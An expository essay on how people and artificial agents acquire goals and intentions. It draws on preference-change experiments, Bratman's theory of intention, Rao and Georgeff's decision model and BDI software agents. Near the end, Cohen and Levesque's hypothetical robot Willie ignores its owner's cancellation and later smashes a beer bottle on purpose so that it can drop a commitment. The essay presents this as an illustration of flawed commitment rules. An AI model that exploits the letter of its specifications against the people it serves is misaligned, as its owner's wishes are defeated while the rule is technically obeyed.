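L. A. Paul is less confident that people can choose such changes rationally. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child and an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Someone who accepts the offer may be delighted with her new life, but she could not have known beforehand what it would be like.

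Standard decision theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, using their own preferences. Suppose that Kate's choice between medicine and law would change her in Paul's sense. With invented numbers, and assuming that she would succeed in either career, she might value them like this:

| Preferences used | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences now | 4 | 6 |
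| Those she would have as a surgeon | 9 | 2 |
| Those she would have as a lawyer | 3 | 8 |

Her present preferences favor law, but whichever career she takes up, she will later think that she chose well. She can't conclude that medicine is better just because its 9 is higher than law's 8, since the numbers belong to different sets of preferences and a point may not be worth the same in both.

Paul goes further and doubts that Kate could fill in the table. If Kate does not know what either life would be like for her, she cannot say how much she values it, even by her present preferences. She could ask surgeons and lawyers how satisfied they are, and she would learn something about the average person who entered each profession and stayed in it. But she may not resemble that person, and Paul worries that if Kate simply follows the statistics, she gives up trying to choose based on what she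 herself cares about.

Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover a new kind of life and the preferences that come with it. Someone can want this discovery for its own sake, without assuming that she will like what she finds. This helps with the choice between becoming a vampire and staying human. It helps Kate less, because she would discover something new in either medicine or law. A preference for discovery is as general as the wish for something to live for, so she has the same difficulty choosing between the two professions.

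Careers are also less alien than vampirism. Kate can shadow a surgeon for a week, and she can leave medical school after a year if she hates it. Callard objects that Paul focuses too much on a single decision, when people usually acquire new values over a long period in which they can learn and reconsider. That seems right about Kate, but it doesn't completely solve the problem. Her preferences may already have shifted by the time she reconsiders, and some experiments suggest that people's values can shift even while they are choosing.

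### What is in place at the start

All five philosophers allow that Kate could end up with a final goal she did not have as a teenager. They disagree about what she needs to have at the start:

| Account | What Kate has at the start | How she gets the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidtz | A wish for something to live for, and unchosen goals such as being good at what she does | She picks a career and grows devoted to it |
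| Williams | Motives of many kinds, including loyalties and emotional reactions | She deliberates from them, partly by using her imagination |
| Millgram | The capacity to learn from what she enjoys | She tries the work and finds out what is good about it |
| Callard | A dim sense that the work is worth valuing | She trains herself to see its value better |
| Paul | Preferences that cannot properly rank the two lives, and perhaps a wish to discover a new one | Living that life changes her |

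In the first two accounts, the new goal gets its initial support from motives Kate already has. Only Schmidtz includes a goal of acquiring goals among these motives. In Millgram's account, an earlier goal may only give someone the occasion to learn. Suppose Michelle first looked after the tree because a neighbour had asked her to and she wanted to be helpful. That goal explains why she fetched the watering can, but it does not support what she learned about challenges. If the neighbour moved away, she would have just as much reason to look for another sick tree.

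## Comparing two job offers: experiments on values that change during choice

If Kate's values can shift while she compares medicine with law, she may not end up choosing by the values she started with. Psychologists have looked for such shifts in smaller decisions, where they can ask people how much each consideration matters before showing them the options, and again later.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, did this with two imaginary job offers. Eighty undergraduates in Los Angeles imagined that they were about to graduate and were waiting to hear from employers in marketing. They rated how desirable various features of a job would be, from −5 to +5, and how important the commute, office, salary and holidays would be, from 0 to 8. After a short unrelated task, they read offers from two department store chains:

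| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holidays | Minimal | Much better |

One job was in a lively part of town with good shops and restaurants, and the other was in a dull industrial area. Half of the students read that Splendor had the lively location, and the other half read that Bonnie's Best did. They all chose a job and then rated the same features again.

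Location had a large effect on the choice. When Splendor was in the lively area, 92% of students chose it, and when it was in the dull area, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. The students' ratings of the other features also changed. They now rated the features of the job they chose as more desirable overall, compared with those of the job they rejected, than they had at the start. Their ratings of the importance of the commute, office and holidays also shifted in favour of the chosen job, but the importance of salary did not shift reliably.

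Traditional decision theory does not predict this. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, a later study that used the same two offers, writes out the traditional calculation:

*T*(Splendor) = *W*(office) × *A*(office) + *W*(commute) × *A*(commute) + *W*(salary) × *A*(salary) + *W*(holidays) × *A*(holidays)

Each *W* is the importance of a feature, and each *A* is how much the person likes what Splendor offers on that feature. She calculates the same kind of sum for Bonnie's Best and takes the job with the higher total. A lively location adds a term to the sum, but it gives her no reason to change her view of cubicles.

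### Before the students had chosen

The students in the first experiment gave their second ratings after choosing, so they might just have been justifying a decision they had made. In a second experiment, with another 80 students, Simon and colleagues removed the information about location and added a delay. They told the students that a large corporation was thinking of buying one of the two chains, which would eliminate the new jobs there, so the students had to wait before deciding. While waiting, the students rated the features again and then said which job they were leaning towards. After learning that there would be no buy-out, they chose a job and gave their last ratings.

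The researchers multiplied desirability by importance and combined the results into a score, with higher numbers favouring Splendor. They left out four students who changed their minds after the delay. The average scores were:

| | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Students who chose Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

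Students who chose Bonnie's Best had made three quarters of their shift in values before they committed, while those who chose Splendor hardly changed as they waited, and their only reliable change came later. So the evidence that values shift before a choice comes mainly from the Bonnie's Best group. The groups also differed before they had seen any offers, which suggests that their original preferences still influenced the decision.

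### How the weights and the choice settle together

Simon and colleagues explain their results by constraint satisfaction, which works much like the coherence theory we applied to Nora's holiday. The weights in Nora's table stayed fixed while she looked for the best plan, but in their model the importance of a feature can change along with the choice.

The model is a network in which each option and each feature has an activation level. Things that go together, such as Splendor and a short commute, raise each other's activation, and rivals lower each other's. Every link works in both directions, so a feature can strengthen an option and be strengthened by it. The network adjusts the levels until they stop changing.

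A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a student rates the importance of the commute at 6, the office at 4, salary at 6 and holidays at 5. If we add up the ratings of the features that favour each job, Bonnie's Best leads by 11 to 10. Splendor then gains 3 points for a lively location, which puts it ahead by 13 to 11.

Now suppose that the lead affects how important each feature is. Each feature that favours Splendor rises above its starting value by an eighth of Splendor's current lead, and each feature that favours Bonnie's Best falls by the same amount. A lead of 2 moves each of the four features by 0.25, which increases the lead to 3. The lead then grows to 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. At 4, the commute has an importance of 6.5, the office 4.5, salary 5.5 and holidays 4.5, and Splendor leads by 14 to 10.

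The student could truthfully say that she chose Splendor because the commute matters more to her than the salary, but she rated the two equally before the offers arrived. Her original ratings and the location determined which job she chose, and the process of choosing then made that job seem more clearly better. This may explain why the students in the first experiment were so confident, with averages above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, although each job was better in two ways and worse in two others.

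### Two bets and two orders of preference

The students with the job offers answered much the same questions each time. In older experiments, people's preferences depended on how the researchers asked about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
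| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average amount a person would win per game if she played many times. For the safer bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them (73%) asked for more money for the riskier one. The opposite inconsistency was rare. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later contradicted them, so they were not just indifferent between the bets.

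Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough, so a bet that could pay $16 gets a high price. When they choose between two bets, they can compare the chances of winning directly, and the safer one often looks better. One student explained that his assessment of the riskier bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

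The effect was weaker when students said what they would pay for a bet instead of what they would sell it for. But it also occurred when 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found it among gamblers in Las Vegas. Slovic writes in *The construction of preference* that many researchers concluded from such findings that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them.

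The students' goal of winning money presumably stayed the same, but they had no single ranking of the bets that both questions could bring out. These experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people always bring a complete set of preferences to a decision, but they do not show that anyone acquired a new goal.

Some of the students also revised their answers after further thought. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had three times chosen the safer of two bets, but in his last round of pricing had valued it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. If he stood by all his answers, an experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could then repeat the trades.

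The researchers interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their original answers were right. The threat of losing points gave the students a reason to become consistent, but no reason to change the choice rather than the price.

### Whether choosing changes liking

Researchers have also studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all of them again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Lee and Holyoak (2024) note that psychologists have commonly interpreted this change as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected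 something one liked about as much as the item one chose.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone in a group rates two posters at 7, but half of them really like the first at 8 and the second at 6, and the other half the reverse. If they choose the poster they really prefer and then rate both accurately, the chosen poster rises to 8 and the rejected one falls to 6. The gap between the ratings has grown by 2 points, although nobody's preferences have changed.

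This can happen even if some people choose the poster they like less. If a quarter of them do, the average gap is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point. Their choices give the researchers information that the first ratings missed.

Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds. After children had chosen sticker A over sticker B, the experimenters offered them B or a third sticker, C, and the children chose B only 37% of the time. The experimenters expected them to choose B half the time if their preferences hadn't changed, so they took the result as a sign that rejecting B had made children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of these three orders. If all the orders were equally common to begin with, children should choose B only a third of the time.

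To test their criticism, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference too small to be reliable. The choice cannot have caused the movement in the second group, because those students had not yet chosen. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students and told them they would definitely get the print they chose, the averages were 1.94 and 0.94. This larger difference suggested that choosing might have some effect of its own, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

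Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though a version of it is true in a particular case. The criticism still holds, because the experiment with the art prints does not depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also produced the usual pattern in a computer simulation of people whose true preferences never changed.

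Researchers have since found ways to remove the problem. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reveal what they already preferred. They still came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen.

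The best summary of this work is a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. It combines 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants, and finds an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is conventionally between small and medium. There was no sign that researchers had published only their successes. Izuma and Murayama had earlier estimated 0.26 from four studies, compared with 0.61 in research that ignored the problem. Choosing therefore does seem to change liking, though less than psychologists once thought. Some caution is still needed, because *Does choice change preferences?*, which describes a large experiment with real incentives, lists unreliable measures of preference, hypothetical choices and deception as typical problems in this literature.

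Chen and Risen's criticism has less force against the job-offer experiments. In free-choice experiments, researchers pick two items with similar first ratings, which can hide a real difference between them. Simon and colleagues used the same features for every student, regardless of the student's ratings. If the students' preferences had been fixed and their ratings only slightly inaccurate, the two groups should have differed about as much at the start as at the end. But the gap between their average scores in the second experiment grew from 0.18 to 0.31 and then to 0.38. A passing mood could still have influenced both a student's choice and the ratings she gave around the same time.

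### Explaining a choice one did not make

All these experiments rely on what people say about their preferences. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people can give reliable reasons for a choice they have just made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

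People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported afterwards were included. Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, which could not have been why they chose the other one. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

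Recent work suggests that the name "choice blindness" may exaggerate what happens. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they mentioned the swap. Some participants also later identified swaps they had not reported at the time. The researchers conclude that people often notice but hesitate to say so, for instance because they think they pressed the wrong key.

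This is good evidence that people sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. But a wider pupil doesn't prove conscious recognition of the swap, and people identified the unreported swaps only after the researchers had told them about the manipulation. These experiments also used different pictures and gave people five seconds to look before they answered, so we can't use them to estimate how many people noticed the card trick in 2005. Even people who noticed sometimes defended a picture they had not chosen, so it is still risky to take their explanations at face value.

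The same problem could affect the feedback people give to AI systems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) extended the method to written text. It asked 50 people to compare pairs of responses and justify their preferences, and sometimes presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

In answer to Chen and Risen, Johansson (2013) used swaps in a choice blindness experiment to show that a choice can change later preferences. The argument is strong because the person really chose the other item, so her choice cannot reveal a hidden preference for the one she was given. In a related experiment, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected a face they had wanted, because they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. This too changed their later preferences.

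### Whether a shift in weights is a new goal

None of the students who compared the job offers began to want something completely new. They presumably already preferred a short commute to a long one and more money to less, but how much these things mattered to them changed. Most people also want a short commute for the sake of other things, such as seeing more of their family. Simon and colleagues note that preferences are unlikely to reverse for features like salary, where more is simply better.

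Weights can still matter a great deal. Two surgeons may both care about their patients and their children, but one takes every extra shift and the other goes home at five. If comparing two jobs could permanently change how much Kate's future family counted against her work, it would change her life even if it added nothing to her list of goals. The job-offer experiments do not show such an effect, because the decision was imaginary and participants gave their last ratings straight after it. In a follow-up, Simon (2008) notes that the little evidence then available, from a somewhat different kind of judgement, suggested that constructed preferences tend to be limited in scope.

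It is also unclear whether the students reached their new weights by reasoning. In the first experiment, the location largely determined which job a student chose, and her ratings of the commute and the office then moved to match. Good restaurants near the office are a reason to take the job, but they don't give her a reason to mind a cubicle less. A real offer might make her imagine a 40-minute drive and learn how much she would hate it, and Williams counted this use of the imagination as deliberation. But imagining the drive should have much the same effect wherever the restaurants are, so it probably doesn't explain why her ratings depended on the location. Reasoning is an even less likely explanation for the holiday destinations, since the people who "chose" them had seen only nonsense letters.

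This also creates a problem for Richardson's proposal that people should specify their goals in whatever way fits best with their other goals. If Nora's feelings about trains and mountains shift as she begins to favour Sicily, the plan will fit her goals better simply because she is favouring it. To guard against this, she could write down what matters to her before she looks at any holidays. Simon and colleagues similarly suggest that the traditional calculation could serve as a benchmark for how far a person's preferences have moved. Nora need not always return to her list, because she may have learned something since writing it, but she would know that there was a change to explain.

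One way to test whether a student had acquired a new goal would be to withdraw the offer. Suppose she chose Splendor and came to think that a private office was very important, and then Splendor cancelled the job. If she turned down better-paid work elsewhere because it came with a cubicle, she would be pursuing a private office independently of the choice that first made it seem important. If she readily took the job with the cubicle, her higher rating of the private office was probably just part of deciding on Splendor.

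## The politician and the Senate seat: intentions as results and as starting points

A student who accepts a real job at Splendor stops comparing offices and commutes and starts looking for a flat near the shop. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this kind of change central to his theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thinks people settle some questions in advance because they have little time to think when the moment comes and need to coordinate what they do with their own later actions and other people's.

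Deciding to take the job changes the student's later thinking. She treats the question of where to work as closed unless something important changes, for instance if she reads that Splendor is close to bankruptcy. She now has to work out the means, such as how to move her furniture. She also stops considering anything that would clash with the job, such as a language course in Madrid in the month she starts.

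Merely wanting the job would not have had these effects. In the lecture *Practical reasoning agents*, Richard Williams quotes Bratman's example of playing basketball in the afternoon. Bratman's desire to play is only a "potential influencer" of what he does, and he still has to weigh it against his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes, he plays.

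### Why intending is more than wanting

Bratman denies that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, though defenders of the belief-desire model might say that an intention is just the desire that wins. One of his reasons is that people have to meet stricter standards for what they intend than for what they want. There is nothing wrong with wanting to spend Saturday night at the opera and also wanting to spend it at a football match, but it is a mistake to intend to do both while knowing that they start at the same time. Similarly, someone who intends to go to the opera and knows that she has to book makes a mistake if she neither books nor changes her mind, but she could do neither without error if she only wanted to go.

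Ties between options also make it hard to treat an intention as the strongest desire. Suppose someone can see an opera on Thursday or Friday, and both days suit her equally well. She picks Thursday. From then on she looks for Thursday seats and turns down other invitations for that night, though she need not want the Thursday performance any more than before.

A defender of the reduction can answer that an intention is a desire with some further feature, such as lasting for a certain time. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a definition of this sort in 1990. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes their definition as based on how an agent's beliefs and goals develop over time. An agent with the most stubborn kind of intention keeps a goal until she believes she has achieved it or cannot achieve it. Rao and Georgeff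 instead follow Bratman and treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire.

It is unclear how much depends on this choice. Cohen and Levesque define intention using only beliefs and goals, but they require the goal to persist, which is one of the features that Bratman says ordinary desires lack. Their definition therefore fits his view that intending involves more than wanting something at a particular moment, even though it doesn't add a third attitude.

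Any account of intention also has to deal with side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff represent an agent's beliefs and goals as sets of possible worlds, where she has something as a goal only if it is true in all of her goal worlds. Every world she believes possible must have a matching goal world, but she can also have goal worlds that match nothing she believes possible. The filling can be painless in one of these. Pain is then absent from at least one of her goal worlds, so it is not one of her goals. This fits the fact that she would be delighted if the dentist turned out to have a painless method.

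### Phil's choice

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, started from Bratman's claim that deliberation leads to intentions and showed how an agent could use calculation to form them. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, worth 200 to him, or run for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can also commission a poll first, with a 0.42 chance that a majority will favour a Senate run.

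If *p* is Phil's chance of winning, running for the Senate has an expected value of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 200*p*. When *p* is 0.5, this equals the 200 he would get from the House. By this standard, he should run for the Senate if he is more likely than not to win.

The value of the poll depends on how well it predicts the election. Suppose that in a hundred races like this one, the poll would be favourable in 42 and Phil would win 24 of those. It would be unfavourable in the other 58, and he would win 16. His chance of winning is then about 0.57 after a favourable poll, about 0.28 after an unfavourable one, and 0.40 if he does not commission a poll. He has four plans worth comparing:

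| Plan | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Stand for the House without a poll | 200 | 200 |
| Run for the Senate without a poll | 0.40 × 300 + 0.60 × 100 = 180 | 100 |
| Poll, then stand for the House whatever the answer | 200 | 200 |
| Poll, then run for the Senate if the answer is favourable and stand for the House if not | 0.24 × 300 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.58 × 200 = 206 | 100 |

If Phil wants the highest expected value, he should poll first and choose based on the result. The poll is worth 6 to him because it raises the best expected value he can get from 200 to 206. It would be worth nothing if it predicted the election so badly that he would make the same choice whatever the result.

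Phil might instead follow a worst-case rule, maximin, and choose the plan whose worst result is best. Standing for the Senate could leave him with 100, which is worse than any result of standing for the House, so he should stand for the House. He will do so whatever the poll shows, so the rule gives him no reason to consult the poll or to avoid it.

With maximin, Phil simply intends to stand for the House. With expected value, he intends to run for the Senate if he has done a poll and the majority said yes, and to stand for the House if the majority said no. Rao and Georgeff say that, in general, maximin yields unconditional intentions and expected value yields conditional ones.

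Their version of maximin gets this result by planning only for the worst outcome of each uncertain event. That does no harm here, but it would be a poor way to plan if a favourable poll guaranteed victory. Phil would still commit to the House, although even a cautious person could plan to run for the Senate after a favourable poll, since there would then be no risk of losing.

Phil's payoffs, options and beliefs about the voters are the same under both rules. They are not enough to determine what he will intend, because he also needs a way of choosing under uncertainty. This is not a goal in the ordinary sense, since Phil is not doing anything for the sake of maximin, though we could call it an attitude to risk and count it as part of what he wants.

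It is also unclear whether a man with the conditional intention has the goal of becoming a senator. If a reporter asks whether he is running, he can honestly say that he has made up his mind and that whether he runs depends on the poll. He is already acting on his intention when he hires the pollster, but he is not yet raising money for a Senate campaign. If the poll goes well, he can start raising it without deliberating again about which seat to seek. His goal for the next six months is then an output of his earlier deliberation, but he begins to pursue it only after he has the poll results.

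### Removing branches from the tree

Decision theorists draw choices like Phil's as a tree, with one kind of fork for what the agent chooses and another for what chance determines. Rao and Georgeff show how to turn such a tree into a set of possible worlds by splitting it at the chance forks. Phil's tree becomes four worlds, with the probabilities in the example above:

- The poll would be favourable and he would win the Senate seat (0.24).
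- The poll would be favourable and he would lose (0.18).
- The poll would be unfavourable and he would win (0.16).
- The poll would be unfavourable and he would lose (0.42).

Phil cannot choose which of these worlds he is in, but each contains branches for his own choices. He forms an intention by keeping some branches and cutting off the rest. In the two worlds with a favourable poll, he keeps the branch on which he polls and runs for the Senate. In the other two, he keeps the branch on which he polls and runs for the House.

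In Rao and Georgeff's model, deliberation can only narrow an agent's options. Goals and intentions are increasingly selective choices from the futures the agent believes to be open. A desire can conflict with other desires or be impossible to satisfy, but a goal, in their sense, is a chosen desire that is consistent with the agent's other goals and that she believes she can achieve. Intentions are selected from these goals, so Phil can come to intend only something that was already among his options and already one of his goals in this sense.

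This suits Phil, who knows what the House and the Senate are like, better than it suits Nora's holiday. When Nora began, her tree had no branch for travelling around Sicily by train, and most of her work was thinking of that option. The model can represent her before and after she has the idea, because an agent's set of worlds can change with time, but it does not explain how the new branch got there.

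Phil also uses the same values of 300, 200 and 100 throughout, and his deliberation never gives him a reason to revise them. In contrast, the students who compared the two jobs shifted their ratings of the features as they chose. Formal models commonly hold such values fixed. In *How to decide what to do?*, Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre compare decision theory with models based on beliefs, desires and intentions, and find that all of them contain some representation of motivation, such as a utility function or a set of goals. These models can show in detail how a goal like running for the Senate results from deliberation, while taking for granted what makes it worth pursuing.

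### What Phil had already decided

Rao and Georgeff suggest that Phil may already have intended to become rich and famous. Thinking about how to do that could have led him to consider the House, the Senate and the poll. In that case, his problem arose from an earlier intention, and solving it produced a new one.

Phil's intention to become rich and famous is too general to predict what he will do next, because he might also have gone into television. But it explains why he was comparing two political offices rather than options that offer neither wealth nor fame. Once he settles on a Senate campaign, he has new problems to solve, such as whom to hire and where to speak first.

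An earlier intention can also remove options. Suppose Phil had already decided to run for the Senate before he thought about polls. Rao and Georgeff say that the House would then not appear in his tree. With the probabilities above, he would expect 180 from running, and the poll would be worthless to him because he would run whatever it showed. If he put the House back among his options, he could get 200 for certain, or an average of 206 by polling first.

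The original decision may still have been sound. Perhaps in January Phil's chance of winning was 0.6, which made the Senate worth 220, and by March a popular governor had entered the race and reduced his chance to 0.4. Phil would miss this change if he never reconsidered his decisions, but reconsidering them every morning would leave him little time to campaign. In Bratman's theory, intentions resist reconsideration, but the theory does not specify precisely how much they should.

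### Agents made of beliefs, desires and intentions

Programmers have used Bratman's theory to design software agents, which are programs that act in a changing environment without step-by-step instructions. In the belief-desire-intention design, or BDI for short, the program keeps separate records of how it represents the world, what it might try to achieve and what it is trying to achieve. Richard Williams sets out a cycle that such a program repeats:

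1. Take in new information and update the beliefs.
2. Use the beliefs and the current intentions to generate options, which programmers call desires.
3. Select some of the options, which become intentions.
4. Find a plan for carrying out the intentions.
5. Carry out the plan.

He uses "deliberation" for the second and third steps, which settle what to achieve, and "means-ends reasoning" for the fourth, which settles how to achieve it. The doctor who reasons from health to rubbing is deliberating if we read Aristotle literally, but these programmers would say he has finished deliberating and is only planning.

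The second step also reverses what a follower of Hume would expect, because it takes in beliefs and earlier intentions and produces desires. But a programmer wrote the rule that produces the desires, and usually gave the program some goal to start with. According to Richard Williams, the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system, begins with a top-level goal and a library of ready-made plans. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) say in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that most BDI systems still rely on plans fixed in advance.

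*Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on logical methods for distributed artificial intelligence, illustrates a simple system of this kind with a thirsty man called John. John's goal is to quench his thirst, and he has two plans. He can open the tap and drink water, or he can get a bottle of soda and drink that. If he chooses soda, he acquires a new goal, to have a bottle of soda. His plan for that is to open the refrigerator and take a bottle out. He can perform these actions directly, so he needs no further plan, just as Aristotle's doctor needs none once he reaches rubbing.

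Suppose the refrigerator contains no soda. The program drops intentions it cannot carry out, so John no longer intends to drink soda, but he is still thirsty. In one version of the program, an agent left with no intentions puts its remaining goals back on the list of things to respond to. The program then searches for a plan again, and this time it can find one that uses the tap. While an intention remains, the program lists only the next step of the current plan, so the tap is never an option while John is walking to the refrigerator. His commitment to soda consists largely of the program not generating other options.

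When several plans fit, such as getting soda or getting water, the program looks for a further plan for choosing among them. If it finds none, it picks one at random. The goal of having a bottle of soda can therefore be the output of a process much like a coin toss. That goal still explains why John opens the refrigerator, just as Kate's choice of medicine would explain why she took chemistry even if she had no reason to prefer medicine to law.

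Rao and Georgeff (1995) report in *BDI Agents* that decision theorists doubt whether an agent needs all three attitudes of belief, desire and intention. A program needs intentions because working out the best action takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. If it could work out the best action instantly from its beliefs and desires, it could do so afresh at every moment and would not need a record of what it had decided. Bratman gives a similar reason why people need intentions.

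### How often to think again

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider. They simplified the test environment from *Introducing the Tileworld*, a simulation of a robot in a world that changes unpredictably. In their version, the robot scored points by reaching holes on a grid before they disappeared. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

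A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a robot is always ten steps from the nearest hole and takes a second over each step. The bold robot walks straight there and discovers only on arrival whether the hole still exists. The cautious robot pauses to think before every step, and sets off for another hole as soon as its target disappears. In a calm world, each hole has a 1% chance of disappearing every second, and in a fast world the chance is 10%. On average, the robots would fill this many holes a minute:

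| | Calm world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Bold robot | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Cautious robot that thinks for a tenth of a second each time | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Cautious robot that thinks for a second each time | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The bold robot wins in the calm world because its target is usually still there, while the quick-thinking cautious robot wins in the fast world because it abandons hopeless journeys. If thinking takes as long as walking, the cautious robot loses in both worlds, because each journey takes twice as long and its target has more time to disappear. How often a robot should reconsider therefore depends on how long thinking takes as well as how fast the world changes.

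Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its mind, but it can't always know when that is without reconsidering. People have partial solutions to this problem. Phil, for example, could decide in advance to think again if a strong rival enters the race or his donors leave, and otherwise to get on with the campaign. These plans are themselves intentions, and he might choose them well or badly.

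The robots also have an easier problem than Phil. The points for each hole are fixed, so by reconsidering they can only find a better way to score. If Phil reconsidered his Senate campaign, he might find that he no longer cares much about being famous. The experiment measures how well an agent serves the goals it has, and does not cover reconsideration that changes those goals.

### When to give up a goal

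Cohen and Levesque illustrated the problem of commitment with a household robot called Willie, whose story Richard Williams retells. Willie's owner asks for a beer. Twenty minutes later there is no beer, and Willie explains that it intended to fetch one but decided to do something else. The manufacturer fits Willie with stronger commitments. Next time, the owner asks for a beer and then says not to bother, but Willie brings it anyway.

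After more adjustments, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie gets it, starts towards him, smashes the bottle on purpose and leaves. Willie explains that its specifications require it to drop any commitment that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible to fulfil.

Richard Williams distinguishes two policies for keeping intentions. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with single-minded commitment also gives up if it believes success has become impossible. Neither policy would make Willie put the beer back when the owner changes his mind, because fetching it is still possible. Willie would need what Cohen and Levesque call a relativized commitment, which lapses under a specified condition, in this case that the owner no longer wants the beer.

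Relativized commitment is a natural way to represent intentions that serve other goals. Nora's intention to buy fish should lapse if her friends cancel, even if the stall is open and the monkfish is excellent. But a rule about when to drop a goal does not explain what is wrong with smashing the bottle, since Willie obeyed such a rule. Willie lacked any tendency to keep its goal achievable while it had it. A person who intends to meet a friend at six charges her phone and leaves early enough to catch the train. If she deliberately missed the train so that she could stop intending to go, we would doubt that she had ever seriously intended to go.

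Researchers now also use machine learning for parts of the BDI cycle. Agiollo and Omicini survey this work, grouping it by whether the learned part handles beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They distinguish several kinds of learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for reaching particular goals and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The rewards play much the same role as Phil's 300, 200 and 100, since they are given and the program can use them to learn which plans to adopt.

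Agiollo and Omicini also criticise a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers build agents around a learned model and ignore notions like belief, desire and intention. They mainly fear that this will weaken the engineering of intelligent systems. Ignoring these notions also makes it harder to tell which goals an agent had before it began to deliberate. In John's program, anyone can read the list of goals before and after each cycle. If an agent keeps no such list, an observer has to infer its goals, for instance from what it does.

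### Whether deciding gives Phil a reason

Bratman's theory faces an objection about intentions that a person should never have formed. Suppose Phil decides, without a poll, to run for the Senate rather than the House because he envies a colleague who sits in the Senate. By his own values, running for the Senate is worth 180 and running for the House is worth 200. If intending to run for the Senate gave him a new reason worth 25 to do so, that option would now be worth 205. He would have turned a bad choice into a good one just by making it. Anyone could then acquire a reason to do anything, however foolish, by intending to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

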